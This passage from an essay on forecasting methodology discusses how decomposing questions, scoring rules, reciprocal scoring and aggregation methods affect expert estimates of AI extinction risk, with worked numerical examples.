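| 60% | 7.8% | 58% | 6.6% |
| 90% | 59% | 82% | 37% |

Critics of long chains say that they bias the answer downward, and a commenter on Morris's post guessed that estimates of extinction would be much lower if forecasters built them up from several questions. One reason is that people forget to condition each step on the earlier ones. If the first three steps have happened, safety has already gone badly, and step 4 should look more likely than it does today. A respondent who writes 30% for that step when it should be 60% halves the final probability. The chain also leaves out any catastrophe that skips a step, such as one caused by a weaker AI system that nobody meant to deploy.

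Defenders can reply that both mistakes are fixable. A form can state the assumptions at every step and end with a question about all other routes. It can also reverse the chain and list what has to go right. Someone who gives each of five safeguards a 90% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones held, has implied a 41% chance that at least one fails. If every failure meant catastrophe, this chain would push the answer up for the same reason that the other pushed it down. A big gap between the two versions would show that the multiplication strongly affects the answer.

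Critics make the opposite complaint about lists of routes, that splitting a branch into pieces raises its total, as the fault-tree experiments showed. Suppose a respondent believes that each of three routes to catastrophe has a 1% chance, and that no two can happen together. With the same weight of 0.2, she answers 12.4% to one question about all three, but 10.8% to each of three separate questions, which adds up to 32.4%. Asking for the total first and then having her divide it among the routes is a partial remedy. This prevents the list from raising the total, but it also prevents her from correcting the total when the list reminds her of something she had overlooked.

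Listing the separate routes to an outcome doesn't always raise the total probability people give. In one scenario studied by Ingendahl and colleagues, people had a 58% chance of catching an infection, made up of chances of around 8% for each of seven kinds of flea. Every participant read the 58% figure, but one group also read the seven smaller ones. A few people in that group gave a much lower total, in some cases because they had averaged the small chances instead of adding them. The effect was absent among participants who mentioned the 58% when explaining their answer. The researchers supplied these probabilities, whereas respondents to an AI survey would have to produce their own, but the result still suggests that the survey software should do the addition.

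The direction of the bias depends on whether the form mostly multiplies or mostly adds probabilities, and the errors are unlikely to cancel. A survey could randomly assign respondents to a version with one question, two steps or five steps. LEAP's estimates of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress already supply the second step of the two-step version.

Decomposition also doesn't make people agree. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published estimates of existential hazards. Two of these, for a pandemic caused by research on altered influenza viruses, used the same simple chain of events from a laboratory infection to a global outbreak, yet their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. A chain does let readers find the step responsible for a disagreement, which they can't do with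 two bare percentages.

### Paying for forecasts nobody can check

People might think harder about small probabilities if their answers affected their pay. Karger and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for this, since the Brier score barely penalizes a forecaster who believes 0.01% and writes 1%. Under the Brier score, this misreport adds about a hundredth as much to her expected loss as writing 50% when she believes 60%, compared with nearly half as much under the logarithmic score.

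Either rule can score a forecast only once the outcome is known, which can take decades. *Long range subjective probability* uses forecasts about national borders and nuclear powers that experts made in 1988 and 1997, and that became fully resolvable only in 2022. Few people will work hard today for a payment in 34 years. Extinction questions have a bigger problem, because a forecaster can collect her reward only if humanity survives, in which case the best forecast was 0%. Someone who thinks extinction is 20% likely therefore maximizes her expected payment by answering 0%.

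A bet can get around this if the skeptic pays first. Suppose the skeptic hands over $100 now and the worried party repays it with interest in 24 years, provided anyone is alive. At 4% interest the debt grows to about $256. Someone who believes in a 20% chance of extinction should be willing to promise up to $320, because she may never have to repay it. But the break-even repayment is $256 at a probability of 0.01% and $259 at 1%. Raising the interest rate from 4% to 4.05% changes the repayment by more than that, so the bet can't measure small probabilities.

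Reciprocal scoring rates forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the actual outcome. The organizers randomly divide skilled forecasters into two teams, and each team has to predict the other's median. The organizers can then score everyone within days, even on a question about 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might lead to honest answers. If all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the obvious one to coordinate on.

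Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* on questions with checkable outcomes. They randomly assigned some forecasters to predict other forecasters' answers and some to predict the events themselves under a standard scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. This is good evidence that people who predict each other's answers stay accurate on ordinary questions. It can't show how they behave at probabilities like 1 in 10,000, where outcomes provide little check on their forecasts.

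A forecaster might believe that the chance of extinction is 0.01% but expect the other team's median to be 1% because people like round numbers. Her best answer is then 1%. If everyone reasons this way, both teams predict each other perfectly, and nobody learns that most of them believed something much lower. If the form pulled both teams toward 50%, that would also go undetected.

Reciprocal scoring has bad equilibria, as its designers acknowledge: forecasters can settle on poor answers that none of them gains by changing alone. The designers propose ground rules to discourage collusion and lazy guessing, and they call the resulting scores a "silver standard", to be trusted only where checks against other evidence show they are useful. Their plan to attach a reciprocal question to every long-range forecast would be informative if organizers published both answers. The XPT used reciprocal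 scoring for its long-range questions, so some of its medians for 2100 may partly reflect what participants expected others to write.

### From five answers to one number

A group's estimate can depend heavily on how its forecasts are combined. Suppose five forecasters give AI extinction probabilities of 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The arithmetic mean is 7.2% and the median is 1%. The geometric mean of odds is the fifth root of the product of the five forecasters' odds, p/(1 − p), converted back to a probability. It is 0.47%, about one-fifteenth of the arithmetic mean.

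| Change to the answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 1% | 0.47% |
| 30% becomes 60% | 13.2% | 1% | 0.60% |
| 0.001% becomes 0.00001% | 7.2% | 1% | 0.19% |
| 0.001% becomes 0 | 7.2% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.001% becomes 0, and the analyst replaces it with 1 in a billion | 7.2% | 1% | 0.07% |
| 0.001% becomes 0, and the analyst drops it | 9.0% | 3% | 2.1% |

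The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the most worried person. It is the right choice for someone who thinks exactly one of the five is correct but has no idea which, because each then has a one-in-five chance of being right. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if all five are estimating the same thing and their errors are as likely to multiply the odds by ten as to divide them by ten. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) lists weighted averaging of log-odds, which is closely related, among the methods that have worked in tournaments. Those successes don't show that it works for very small probabilities, where the choice between 0.001% and 0.00001% may mean very little.

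Zeros make that problem worse because the result then depends on how the analyst handles them. It is better to ask respondents who answer 0 a follow-up question during the survey, as Bruine de Bruin and colleagues did. If that is no longer possible, the median is the safest single figure, provided the zeros stay in the data. An analyst who prefers a geometric mean should report it for several values substituted for the zeros.

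None of these rules can remove an error that everyone shares. If the form multiplied all five forecasters' odds by ten, the geometric mean of odds would rise from 0.47% to 4.5%. Asking 5,000 people instead of five would make the estimate more stable, but the estimate would still be nearly ten times too high.
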